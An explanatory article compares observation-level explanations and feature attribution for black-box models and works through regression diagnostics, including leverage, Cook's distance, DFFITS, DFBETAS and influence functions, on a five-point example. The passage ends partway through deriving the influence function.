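# Observation-level explanations of black-box predictions: how they differ from feature attribution and what they inherit from regression diagnostics

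## What is an observation-level explanation, and what is a feature-level one?

An observation-level explanation of a statistical or machine-learning model scores each observation in a dataset by how much it matters to the model or to one of its predictions. A feature-level explanation, or feature attribution, scores the input variables instead. Researchers developed both mainly for black-box models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, whose workings are too complicated to understand by inspection or are kept secret by their owners.

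Suppose an estate agent has a table with one row for each flat sold and columns for floor area, age, distance from the centre and price. A model learns from the table to predict the price of a flat now on the market. A buyer who doubts the prediction can ask about the columns, such as how much of the price comes from the floor area and how much from the location. The buyer can also ask which rows, or earlier sales, led the model to this figure. An observation is one row, consisting of an input and its recorded outcome if there is one. The target point is the input whose prediction needs explaining, here the flat on the market.

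Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, define both kinds of explanation as ways to divide responsibility for a model's output among a set of elements. The elements are features in a feature-level explanation and training observations in an observation-level one. The two also differ in what they hold fixed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, pointed out that most earlier work treated the model as fixed and studied how it arrives at a prediction, whereas they wanted to know where the model itself came from.

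### A five-point example

A straight-line model of five observations is enough to show how the different scores work. The inputs are x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the outcomes are y = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Training, or fitting, a model means choosing its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. A line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. The residual of an observation is its outcome minus the model's prediction for it. A loss function scores how bad each prediction is. Least squares uses the squared residual as the loss and picks the line with the smallest average loss. Here that line is y = 1.4 + 0.4x.

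| x | y | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.4 | −0.4 |

The average loss is 0.4. A line with one input doesn't need an explanation method, but a reader can check every score in this example by hand.

### Scoring the columns

Permutation importance measures how much a model's loss rises when the analyst shuffles one column's values among the rows, leaving the model and the other columns unchanged. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced the measure for ensembles of decision trees, using a single random shuffle. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead give each row the x value of every other row in turn and average the loss over all these pairings. The five-point example has 20 pairings, and their average loss is 4.4, compared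 with 0.4 for the original data. Fisher and colleagues take the ratio of the two losses, here 11. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model does not rely on the column.

Another common procedure is to train a second model without the column and compare its loss with the original model's. Fisher and colleagues distinguish this from permutation importance, because comparing the two models shows how much the fitting algorithm depends on the column but not how much either model does.

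LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction at a time. To apply it to text, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove words at random from a document many times and record the black box's prediction for each altered copy. They then fit a linear model, limited to a few words, to these predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. This linear model is a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model fitted to reproduce the outputs of the model under study. It needs to be accurate only near the target point, so a word may have a large coefficient for one document and matter little across the collection. The five-point line is already linear, so a linear surrogate in x returns the line's slope of 0.4 at every target point.

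An example from Ribeiro and colleagues also illustrates a limit of feature scores, which show which words a classifier relied on but not why it learned to rely on them. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages, yet LIME attributed a prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues had to look at the training messages to find out why. "Posting" appeared in 22% of them, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

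SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) also explains single predictions, with a rule for sharing credit that comes from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, the natural guess for someone who knows nothing about the target point. They then reveal the target point's features one by one and credit each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Since the credit can depend on the order, they average over all orders. With M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

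φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the prediction itself. For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. At x = 10 in the example, this is 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.4, and adding the average prediction of 3.0 gives the prediction of 5.4.

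LIME and SHAP values apply to one target point, but ranking features for the whole model requires a single number per column, which comes from averaging over observations. In SHAP's *bar plot*, a standard chart for this, each bar's length is the mean absolute SHAP value over all the rows supplied. The five SHAP values in the example are −1.2, −0.8, −0.4, 0 and 2.4, so the global importance of x is 0.96, and half of it comes from the observation at x = 10. Permutation importance is similarly uneven. Eight of the 20 pairings involve the same observation, and those eight account for about three quarters of the total loss after scrambling.

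The same thing happens in realistic data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, modelled mortality among 14,407 people with 79 features, and found that some medical measurements had low average importance but mattered a great deal for a few people. An average cannot distinguish a small effect on many people from a large effect on a few, so they recommend plotting one dot per person.

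Splitting a column score by row in this way still does not produce an observation-level explanation. The 2.4 at x = 10 describes what the fitted line does with an input of 10, and this line would give any new input of 10 the same 2.4, even if the training data contained no such observation.

### Scoring the rows

The most direct way to score a row is case deletion, which means deleting the row, training the model again on the remaining rows (a refit) and comparing the two models. The leave-one-out effect is the prediction with the observation in the training set minus the prediction after deletion and refitting. A positive effect means that the observation pushes the prediction up. Scoring the observations a model learned from, as here, is usually called training data attribution.

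A row score can measure influence on the whole model or on the prediction for one target point. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Influential Instances* illustrates both with a classifier that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. Molnar deleted each of the 222 training penguins in turn and refitted the classifier. Deleting the most influential one changed the predicted probability of "female" by 1.2 percentage points, averaged over the dataset. Penguins with deep bills had the most influence overall, but for the prediction on one particular penguin, the influential ones were heavy as well as deep-billed. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes scopes ranging from a single prediction to the entire distribution of test data. A row that scores high at one end of that range won't necessarily score high at the other, since it may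 matter greatly in one part of the input space and very little elsewhere.

Scores also differ in whether they carry a sign. Molnar's penguin scores average absolute changes, so upward and downward movements don't cancel, but the direction is lost. Signed scores keep the direction, and the meaning of the sign depends on what is measured. Hammoudeh and Lowd call an observation a proponent if its influence is positive, meaning that it improves some measure of quality, such as the loss on a test case, and an opponent if it makes the measure worse. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that deleting the observation would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. The two conventions agree when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, an observation that supports the mistake has a positive score based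 on confidence and a negative score based on loss against the true label.

If a model takes one day to train on 1,000 observations, refitting it once for each observation would take almost three years, according to *Influential Instances*. Many methods therefore estimate the outcome of a refit from derivatives of the loss. The gradient lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each parameter. For the observation at x = 10, the gradient of the squared loss at the fitted line is 0.8 for the intercept and 8 for the slope. Raising either parameter would make the prediction at x = 10 worse, and raising the slope would do so ten times as fast. The gradients sum to zero over all five observations, because otherwise another line would have a smaller average loss.

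The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it records how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. For the average loss in the example it is a two-by-two matrix:

| | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 2 | 8 |
| Slope | 8 | 52 |

When an observation is deleted, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, and the curvature of the loss determines how far the parameters must move before the sum is zero again. An influence function combines the gradient sum and the curvature to give the rate at which the fitted model changes as the weight of one observation changes slightly. Koh and Liang took the technique from robust statistics and made it practical for larger models.

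The row scores described so far concern how the model is fitted. A score can also measure how useful an observation is for reconstructing a model that already exists. In *Observation-specific explanations through scattered data approximation*, Ghidini, Multerer and colleagues (2024) build a surrogate from the black box's predictions at a few selected observations, and score each observation by the size of its coefficient in that surrogate. The scores run from 0 to 1, with 0 for every observation that the surrogate leaves out.

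The two kinds of score can differ completely. In the five-point example, deleting any one outcome would move the line. But once the line is fitted, its predictions at any two of the inputs are enough to redraw it exactly, without the other three observations or any of the recorded outcomes.

A simulation by Ghidini and colleagues shows the separation more clearly. They used a formula, x₁² + x₂² + 1, in place of a trained model and generated 1,000 random inputs for it. Their procedure selected 36 of the inputs, reproduced the formula almost perfectly and gave those 36 positive scores. No model was trained, so none of the 36 inputs could have influenced training. The paper draws its motivation from influential observations in statistics, so a reader could easily mistake its scores for estimates of how a model would change if an observation were deleted and the model refitted. The scores give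 no direct evidence of that change because the procedure doesn't refit anything.

A case between reconstruction and a leave-one-out refit arises when someone downloads a published model but cannot retrain it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that nobody can then recover what an observation contributed during the original training, but that the finished model's sensitivity to it can still be measured. They continue training from the finished parameters, once on all the data and once without the observation, and compare the outputs, averaging over random orderings of the data. This method uses the recorded outcomes and the loss, which reconstruction does not. Because it starts from the finished model, it cannot undo the observation's earlier effect on training, as a leave-one-out refit would.

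### Outliers, unusual inputs and influential observations

An observation can look odd without having much effect on the fit. *Influential Points*, a lesson from a Penn State regression course, shows this with scatter plots. Twenty points lie close to a line with a slope of 5.12, and one more point is added. If the added point is well off the line but near the middle of the horizontal range, it is an outlier because its outcome does not follow the trend of the rest, but the slope barely changes, to 5.04. If it is far to the right but in line with the others, it has an unusual input, and the slope is 4.93. If it is far to the right and well below the line, the slope drops to 3.32. Only this last point is influential, meaning that the fitted line depends heavily on it.

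Even the outlier in the middle raises the standard error of the slope, a measure of the slope's uncertainty, from 0.20 to 0.36. Whether an observation counts as influential therefore depends on the quantity being studied. *Influential Instances* uses "outlier" for any observation far from the others, including one that is far away only in its inputs.

Statisticians have proposed many measures to tell these cases apart. The best known include leverage, which grows as an input becomes more unusual, and Cook's distance, which measures how much the whole fit changes when an observation is removed. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, called the number of measures "bewilderingly large" and concluded that three of them, with some plots, give an analyst the complete picture.

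In the five-point example, the observation at x = 10 has an unusual input, six units above the mean, while no other input is more than three units from it. Yet its residual is only −0.4. The largest residual, 1.0, belongs to the observation at x = 4, whose input is exactly average. An analyst who looked for problems in the residuals would start there and might overlook x = 10. But a residual can be small either because the observation agrees with the others or because it has pulled the line towards itself.

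## How do regression diagnostics measure one observation's influence?

An observation can have a small residual because it agrees with the others or because it has pulled the fitted line towards itself. To tell which, an analyst also needs its leverage, which measures how strongly the observation's outcome moves its own fitted value. For a least-squares model, the analyst can calculate both leverage and the exact effect of deleting any one observation from the original fit, without refitting the model.

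### The hat matrix and leverage

Let n be the number of observations and p the number of coefficients. In the five-point example, n = 5 and p = 2. The matrix X has one row per observation and one column per coefficient. For a straight line, each row holds a 1, which multiplies the intercept, followed by the input, so the last row in the example is (1, 10). The column y holds the outcomes, the column b holds the coefficients, and xᵢ is row i of X written as a column. A prime marks a transpose, which swaps rows and columns.

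At the least-squares fit the gradients of the loss sum to zero. In this notation the condition is X′(y − Xb) = 0, and solving it for b gives

b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

In the example, X′X has the rows (5, 20) and (20, 130). This is the Hessian of the average loss multiplied by n/2, so it holds the same information about curvature. Multiplying b by X gives the fitted values, ŷ:

ŷ = Xb = Hy, where H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′

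Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y. Its entry in row k and column i is the amount by which fitted value k rises when outcome i rises by one. The leverage of observation i is the entry on the diagonal:

hᵢ = xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ

Raising the outcome at x = 10 from 5 to 6 lifts the fitted line at that point from 5.4 to 6.32, so the leverage there is 0.92. A one-unit increase in the outcome at x = 4 lifts the line there by only 0.20.

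The outcomes do not enter H at all. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, puts it, the leverages are the same whether the analyst is modelling economic mobility or sightings of Bigfoot. Leverage always lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all observations add up to p, so their average is p/n, or 0.4 in the example. With a single input column the formula reduces to

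hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean input. The observation at x = 4 sits exactly at the mean and has the minimum, 1/5. At x = 10 the leverage is 1/5 + 36/50.

With several columns, an observation may be extreme in one and ordinary in another. Leverage combines the columns into one number, which the course text *Influential Observations* presents as its main convenience. Distance from the mean adds more to leverage in directions where the inputs vary little. For example, if nearly all the large flats in the estate agent's table are far from the centre, a large flat in the centre has high leverage, even though neither its size nor its location is unusual by itself.

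Leverage also explains why residuals can mislead. If the errors in the outcomes are independent with variance σ², the residual of observation i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ). High-leverage observations therefore tend to have small residuals even when their outcomes are no more accurate than the rest. The studentised residual corrects for this by dividing each residual by its own standard error:

tᵢ = eᵢ / (s√(1 − hᵢ))

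Here eᵢ is the raw residual and s², which is 2/3 in the example, is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. On this scale the residual at x = 10 is the largest in magnitude, at −1.73, although the largest raw residual is at x = 4.

### Deletion without a refit

Deleting observation i subtracts xᵢxᵢ′ from X′X and xᵢyᵢ from X′y. The new coefficients need the inverse of the smaller matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison identity, a formula for updating an inverse after a change of this kind, supplies it:

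(X′X − xᵢxᵢ′)⁻¹ = (X′X)⁻¹ + (X′X)⁻¹xᵢxᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹ / (1 − hᵢ)

Write b₍₋ᵢ₎ for the coefficients after deletion. Multiplying the right-hand side by X′y − xᵢyᵢ, and using the facts that xᵢ′b is the fitted value ŷᵢ and xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ is hᵢ, gives

b₍₋ᵢ₎ = b − (X′X)⁻¹xᵢ × [(1 − hᵢ)yᵢ − ŷᵢ + hᵢyᵢ] / (1 − hᵢ)

The bracket simplifies to yᵢ − ŷᵢ, the residual, which leaves the deletion identity:

b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ = (X′X)⁻¹xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

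Every term on the right-hand side comes from the original fit. For the observation at x = 10, the residual divided by 1 − h is −0.4/0.08 = −5, and (X′X)⁻¹xᵢ is (−0.28, 0.12). Subtracting their product, (1.4, −0.6), from the original coefficients, 1.4 and 0.4, leaves an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The refitted line is y = x, which passes exactly through the other four observations and predicts 10 at x = 10 instead of 5.4. The leave-one-out effect of the observation on its own prediction is 5.4 − 10 = −4.6.

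The quantity eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) is the leave-one-out residual, the error the model would make on observation i if it were fitted without that observation. At x = 10, the line through the other four observations predicts 10 and the recorded outcome is 5, so the error is −5. When the fit includes the observation, the error is −0.4. Including it moves the prediction 92% of the way to the recorded outcome, and this fraction is the observation's leverage, hᵢ.

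This also explains the identity without matrix algebra. The line fitted to the first four observations is y = x. Adding a fifth at x = 10 with an outcome of 10 does not change the fit, because the point lies on that line. Lowering its outcome from 10 to the recorded 5 then lowers the fitted value there by 0.92 per unit, or 4.6 in total, to 5.4.

The identity is exact for least squares and fails, except as an approximation, for models such as logistic regression.

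### Cook's distance

Deletion changes p coefficients at once, and an analyst who wants to rank observations needs one number. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring the change against the uncertainty of the coefficients themselves. A confidence region is a set of coefficient values that are compatible with the data at some chosen level, such as 95%. For least squares it is an ellipsoid centred on b, and Cook used the formula for its boundary as a measure of distance:

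Dᵢ = (b − b₍₋ᵢ₎)′ X′X (b − b₍₋ᵢ₎) / (p s²)

Comparing Dᵢ with the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom shows how far deleting observation i moves the coefficient estimate relative to its confidence regions. If Dᵢ equals the median of that distribution, the deletion moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% confidence region.

Cook's distance also measures how far the fitted line moves, because its numerator equals the sum of the squared changes in all n fitted values. In the example, deleting the observation at x = 10 changes the five fitted values by 0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 4.6 in absolute value. The squares add up to 23, and dividing by p s² = 4/3 gives a Cook's distance of 17.25.

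Substituting the deletion identity into the definition removes the refit, and there are two equivalent ways to write the result:

- with raw residuals, Dᵢ = eᵢ² hᵢ / [p s² (1 − hᵢ)²]
- with studentised residuals, Dᵢ = (tᵢ² / p) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

The factor 1 − hᵢ is squared in the raw form but not in the studentised form, because tᵢ² already contains one copy of it. Some later papers mix the two forms, combining raw residuals with an unsquared 1 − hᵢ. This drops a factor of 1/(1 − hᵢ), which is close to 1 for most observations but large for those with high leverage. At x = 10, it reduces Cook's distance from 17.25 to 1.38. Another mistake is to omit s². The Carnegie Mellon University notes include the error variance in their definition of Cook's distance but leave it out of the shortcut formula, which would give 11.5 here. The omission does not affect the ranking within one dataset, but it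 makes the values depend on the units of the outcome and rules out comparison with the F distribution.

The table gives the diagnostics for all five observations.

| x | Residual | Leverage | Studentised residual | Leave-one-out residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.38 | −1.24 | −1.29 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.28 | −0.29 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
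| 4 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 0.92 | −1.73 | −5.00 | 17.25 |

The observation at x = 4 has the largest raw residual but only the third-largest Cook's distance. Deleting it lowers the line by 0.25 everywhere and leaves the slope at 0.4, because an observation at the mean input has no effect on the slope. The observation at x = 10 has less than half the residual but more than 70 times the Cook's distance.

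### How residual and leverage combine

Cook built the measure because analysts had to judge two numbers for each observation, the studentised residual and the variance of the residual, with no rule for weighing one against the other. Cook opens the paper by asking which of four hypothetical observations matters most to the fit. The model's error variance is 1, the observations' studentised residuals are 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196, and the variances of their residuals are 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

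Four observations with leverages (h) of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and studentised residuals of 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196 have equal influence by Cook's distance. The ratio of each fitted value's variance to its residual's variance is h/(1 − h), which gives 9, 3, 1 and 1/3. Multiplying each ratio by the squared studentised residual gives 9 every time. With three coefficients and 24 residual degrees of freedom, deleting any one of the four would move the coefficient estimate to the edge of the 95% confidence region. An analyst could reject the observations with residuals of 3 and 5.196 as outliers in the outcome, but the other two owe their influence mainly to their inputs. Cook therefore recommended printing the studentised residual and the variance ratio next to the distance.

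Real data show the same thing. A dataset that Longley published in 1967 relates total employment to six economic variables for each year from 1947 to 1962. These are the years that stand out in Cook's analysis, with leverages worked out from the variance ratios in the paper:

| Year | Studentised residual (size) | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.70 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 1951 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
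| 1956 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 1962 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The year 1951 has the largest Cook's distance, 0.61, but 1956 has the largest studentised residual and 1962 has the largest leverage. An analyst who checked only the top year on each of those two measures would have missed 1951. Cook noted that it was the first full year of the Korean War. According to the paper, deleting 1951 moves the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region, although the F distribution with 7 and 9 degrees of freedom gives a value nearer to 26%. The ranking of the years does not depend on this percentage.

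Cook's other dataset, from Hald, has 13 observations and four input variables, and it shows that high leverage makes influence possible but does not guarantee it. Observation 10 has the highest leverage, about 0.70, but its studentised residual is only 0.21 and its Cook's distance is 0.02. Observation 6 has the largest studentised residual, 1.71, but low leverage, and its distance is 0.08. Observation 8 has the largest distance, 0.31, because it has a fair amount of both leverage and residual, though it has the highest value of neither.

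A larger example in the Carnegie Mellon University notes regresses economic mobility in several hundred American communities on the fraction of workers with short commutes. Eight communities are among both the ten with the most extreme studentised residuals and the ten with the largest Cook's distances. The other two are Linton in North Dakota and Plentywood in Montana on the residual list, and Kotzebue and Bethel in Alaska on the Cook's distance list. About 86% to 91% of workers in the two Alaskan towns have short commutes, against 65% to 68% in Linton and Plentywood, so the Alaskan towns' outcomes have more leverage over the line.

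### Influence on a single prediction

A large Cook's distance need not mean a large change in the prediction someone cares about. Cook dealt with this in the last part of the 1977 paper by allowing the analyst to choose any combination of the coefficients as the quantity of interest. One such combination is the prediction z′b at an input z, which need not belong to any observation in the data. The measure then becomes

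Dᵢ(z) = (z′b − z′b₍₋ᵢ₎)² / [s² z′(X′X)⁻¹z]

The numerator is the square of the leave-one-out effect at the target point z, and the denominator is the estimated variance of the prediction there. Methods that attribute a single prediction to training data aim to measure the same effect, usually without squaring it, which preserves its sign. Forty years later, Koh and Liang tried to estimate this effect in models that have no exact formula for it.

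The choice of target point can change the ranking completely. For each observation in the example, the table lists the leave-one-out effect on the predictions at x = 2 and x = 10.

| Deleted observation | Refitted line | Effect at x = 2 | Effect at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | y = 1.97 + 0.32x | −0.41 | 0.21 |
| x = 2 | y = 1.50 + 0.39x | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| x = 3 | y = 1.26 + 0.41x | 0.12 | 0.04 |
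| x = 4 | y = 1.15 + 0.40x | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x = 10 | y = x | 0.20 | −4.60 |

The last observation has by far the most influence on the prediction at x = 10. At x = 2 it ranks third, behind the observations at x = 1 and x = 4, even though its Cook's distance is 36 times the next largest. The lines fitted with and without it cross at x = 7/3, so removing it barely changes predictions near that point. An observation's effect can also change sign from one target point to another. The observation at x = 1 pulls the left end of the line down, which tilts the right end up.

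Cook also proved that, for a given observation, Dᵢ(z) is largest when z is the observation's own input, where it equals p times the ordinary Cook's distance. If deleting an observation hardly changes the prediction at its own input, the change at every other input must be negligible too. An analyst can therefore use a small Cook's distance to rule out an observation for all target points at once. A large Cook's distance doesn't imply a large change at every target point, as the prediction at x = 2 shows.

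The bound applies to changes measured in standard errors of the prediction. In the outcome's units, the change can grow without limit as z moves away from the data. Deleting the last observation moves the prediction at x = 100 by 58.6, nearly 13 times as much as at x = 10, but the standardised change is smaller because the prediction at x = 100 is much more uncertain.

### DFFITS, DFBETAS and the family of measures

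In the same year as Cook's paper, Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, assembled a battery of tools for finding observations with high leverage or influence, based on differences between fits and on derivatives. Two measures from this line of work became standard output in statistical software. DFFITS, for "difference in fits", is the change in an observation's own fitted value, in units of that value's standard error. DFBETAS does the same for one coefficient at a time:

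DFFITSᵢ = (ŷᵢ − xᵢ′b₍₋ᵢ₎) / (s₍₋ᵢ₎√hᵢ)

DFBETASᵢⱼ = (bⱼ − bⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎) / (s₍₋ᵢ₎√cⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of (X′X)⁻¹, and s₍₋ᵢ₎ is the value of s after the deletion. Using s₍₋ᵢ₎ prevents an outlier from inflating the error estimate and so making its own effect look smaller. Both measures keep the sign of the change, with the same convention as the leave-one-out effect, whereas Cook's distance loses the sign by squaring.

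In the example, DFFITS is −1.14, −0.15, 0.25 and 0.91 for the first four observations and undefined for the last. The first four lie exactly on y = x, so s₍₋ᵢ₎ is zero for the last observation and the formula divides by zero. DFBETAS is undefined for the same reason. The most influential observation in the dataset therefore has no score on either measure, and software may print an error, an infinity or a blank for it. Cook's distance is still defined here because it uses the original s. It is undefined only when the leverage is exactly 1, since the remaining observations then cannot determine all the coefficients.

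Apart from such cases the measures are closely related. Setting z equal to xᵢ in Cook's Dᵢ(z) gives the square of DFFITS, with s in place of s₍₋ᵢ₎. Choosing a z that picks out one coefficient gives the square of DFBETAS with the same substitution. Cook's distance and DFFITS thus satisfy

Dᵢ = (s₍₋ᵢ₎² / s²) × DFFITSᵢ² / p

and they rank observations almost identically. DFFITS gives a little more weight to large residuals, because deleting an outlier shrinks s₍₋ᵢ₎. In the Longley data this is just enough to make 1950 and 1956 change places: 1950 has the larger Cook's distance and 1956 the larger DFFITS.

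Chatterjee and Hadi concluded from relationships like these that three measures are enough. Most of the others are redundant because they combine the same quantities. The residual, the leverage and s completely determine Cook's distance and DFFITS, and another summary built from them can only weight them differently. DFBETAS and Dᵢ(z) add the direction in which the fit moves. For example, deleting the observation at x = 4 changes the intercept but not the slope, which no single number for the whole fit can express.

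### How large is too large?

Cook judged the effect of deleting an observation by how far the estimate moves within a confidence region. A move to the edge of the 50% region may be cause for concern, and in an uncomplicated analysis every deletion should keep the estimate well within a region of about 10%. Many practitioners use cut-offs that shrink as the dataset grows. *Regression and DFBETAS* (2023), a blog post, lists 4/(n − p) for Cook's distance, 2√(p/n) for DFFITS and 2/√n for DFBETAS. For leverage, a handout from Carnegie Mellon University gives 2p/n, which is twice the average leverage.

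The DFFITS rule is based on the case where all observations have the average leverage p/n. DFFITS would then be roughly √(p/n) times the studentised residual, so the rule would flag studentised residuals larger than about 2. The rule is not guaranteed to be exact when leverages are uneven, which is when analysts need it.

Applied to the Longley data, with 16 observations and seven coefficients, the rules disagree.

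| Rule | Cut-off | Years above it |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage above 2p/n | 0.88 | none |
| Cook's distance beyond the 50% region | 0.98 | none |
| Cook's distance above 4/(n − p) | 0.44 | 1951, 1962 |
| Cook's distance beyond the 10% region | 0.37 | 1951, 1962 |
| DFFITS above 2√(p/n) | 1.32 | 1950, 1951, 1956, 1962 |

In the five-point example, the 4/(n − p) cut-off for Cook's distance is 1.33, and only the observation at x = 10 exceeds it. The 10% region corresponds to a distance of 0.11, which the observations at x = 1 and x = 4 also exceed. The observation at x = 1 is below the cut-off for DFFITS (1.14 against 1.26) but above the cut-off for the intercept's DFBETAS (1.13 against 0.89).

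The gap between the rules widens with more data. For a straight line fitted to 1,000 observations, 4/(n − p) is about 0.004, while the edge of the 10% region is still at about 0.105. Cook's cut-off is meant to identify deletions that would change the conclusions, and in a large dataset hardly any single deletion will. Cut-offs that shrink as the dataset grows identify observations that are influential relative to the rest, so they still flag some, however little deleting them would change the fit.

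Only residuals come with a proper test. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a studentised residual computed with s₍₋ᵢ₎ follows a t distribution, so an analyst can calculate how surprising a value is. The Carnegie Mellon University notes warn that testing 1,000 ordinary observations at the 5% level would flag about 50 of them, and suggest dividing the level by the number of tests. The regression model gives no comparable distribution for leverage, and the notes stress that comparing Cook's distance with a confidence region is not a hypothesis test. They recommend plotting the scores and looking at the most extreme observations. This seems sounder than relying on a cut-off, since a plot would single out x = 10 in the example and 1951 in Longley's data without one. A plot still won't reveal a cluster of similar observations that mask one another, because deleting one of them leaves the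 others in place.

### Should an analyst delete a flagged observation?

A diagnostic measures how much an observation changes the fit, and a correct record can change it as much as a mistaken one. Welsch and Kuh left the analyst to judge whether flagged data are unusual and helpful, or harmful and in need of modification or deletion. Later teaching materials make this distinction differently.

The slides for IDS 702, a statistics course, give the strictest advice on removing outliers. They say analysts should investigate outliers as possible errors and correct them if they can, but must not remove a value that is neither an error nor implausible. OpenIntro's *Types of Outliers in Linear Regression* (2022) says removal needs "a very good reason" and warns that a financial firm that ignored the largest market swings would soon go bankrupt.

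The Carnegie Mellon University notes give two grounds for deleting an observation: its value must be wrong, such as a blood pressure of 0, or it is an accurate record from a different population, as when a hospital includes burn patients in a study of a cancer drug. The strict rule would keep the burn patients because their records are accurate, even though they provide no information about the drug's effect on cancer. But under the more permissive rule, an analyst who dislikes a result can nearly always find some respect in which an awkward observation belongs to a different population. The year 1951 would be an easy target because it was a war year. Deciding which population the model is about before looking at the diagnostics removes most of that freedom.

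As alternatives to deleting the observation, the notes suggest changing the model or replacing least squares with a robust method that gives outlying observations less influence.

In the five-point example, the diagnostics cannot show whether the influential observation is an error. If someone typed 5 where the outcome was 10, deleting the observation restores the correct line. If outcomes level off somewhere above x = 4, deleting it removes the only evidence of that, and the refitted line will predict 10 where the true outcome is 5. The refitted line fits the remaining four observations perfectly in both cases, so the analyst has to check the source of the data.

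## How does case deletion extend beyond linear regression?

Least squares has an exact formula for deletion because its loss is quadratic, so the curvature does not depend on the coefficients. Most other models have no such formula. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the curvature changes when a deletion changes the coefficients. Statisticians therefore estimate the effect of a deletion from derivatives at the original fit. The main estimates differ in how they treat the deleted observation's contribution to the curvature. That contribution is usually negligible in a large dataset, but ignoring it for the observation at x = 10 in the five-point example makes the estimate 12.5 times too small.

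### From deletion to a small change in weight

The jackknife, a method from the 1950s, deletes each observation in turn and uses the variation among the refitted estimates to judge how uncertain the original estimate is. In 1972 Jaeckel replaced each deletion with a tiny reduction in the observation's weight, which gives the infinitesimal jackknife. Hampel's influence curve of 1974 applies the same derivative in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad values cannot ruin. The curve gives the rate at which an estimate changes as a small share of the data moves to a chosen value. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces precursors of both ideas to work by von Mises in the 1940s.

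The simplest case is a mean, whose influence curve at any value is that value minus the mean. The five outcomes in the running example have a mean of 3, so the influence curve at the outcome 5 is 2. Multiplying this by the observation's weight of 1/5 gives an estimated effect of 0.4 for including the outcome. Deleting it actually lowers the mean from 3 to 2.5, an effect of 0.5. The estimate is slightly too small because it ignores the increase in each remaining outcome's weight from 1/5 to 1/4.

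### Deriving the influence function

The same derivative exists for any model that minimises a smooth average loss. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss of observation i when the parameters are θ, let R(θ) be the average loss over all n observations, and let θ̂ be the fitted parameters, which minimise R. Now give observation i a little extra weight, ε. The new parameters, θ̂(ε), minimise R(θ) + εLᵢ(θ), so the gradient of this sum is zero there:

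∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇Lᵢ(θ̂(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is zero too. By the chain and product rules,

[∇²R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇²Lᵢ(θ̂(ε))] × dθ̂(ε)/dε + ∇Lᵢ(θ̂(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket vanishes and the first is the Hessian of the average loss at the original fit. Write A for this Hessian, since H already stands for the hat matrix, and gᵢ for the gradient of observation i's loss. Solving for the derivative gives the influence function:

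dθ̂/dε = −A⁻¹gᵢ, at ε = 0

Where the average loss curves gently, the other observations offer little resistance and the same gradient moves the parameters further.

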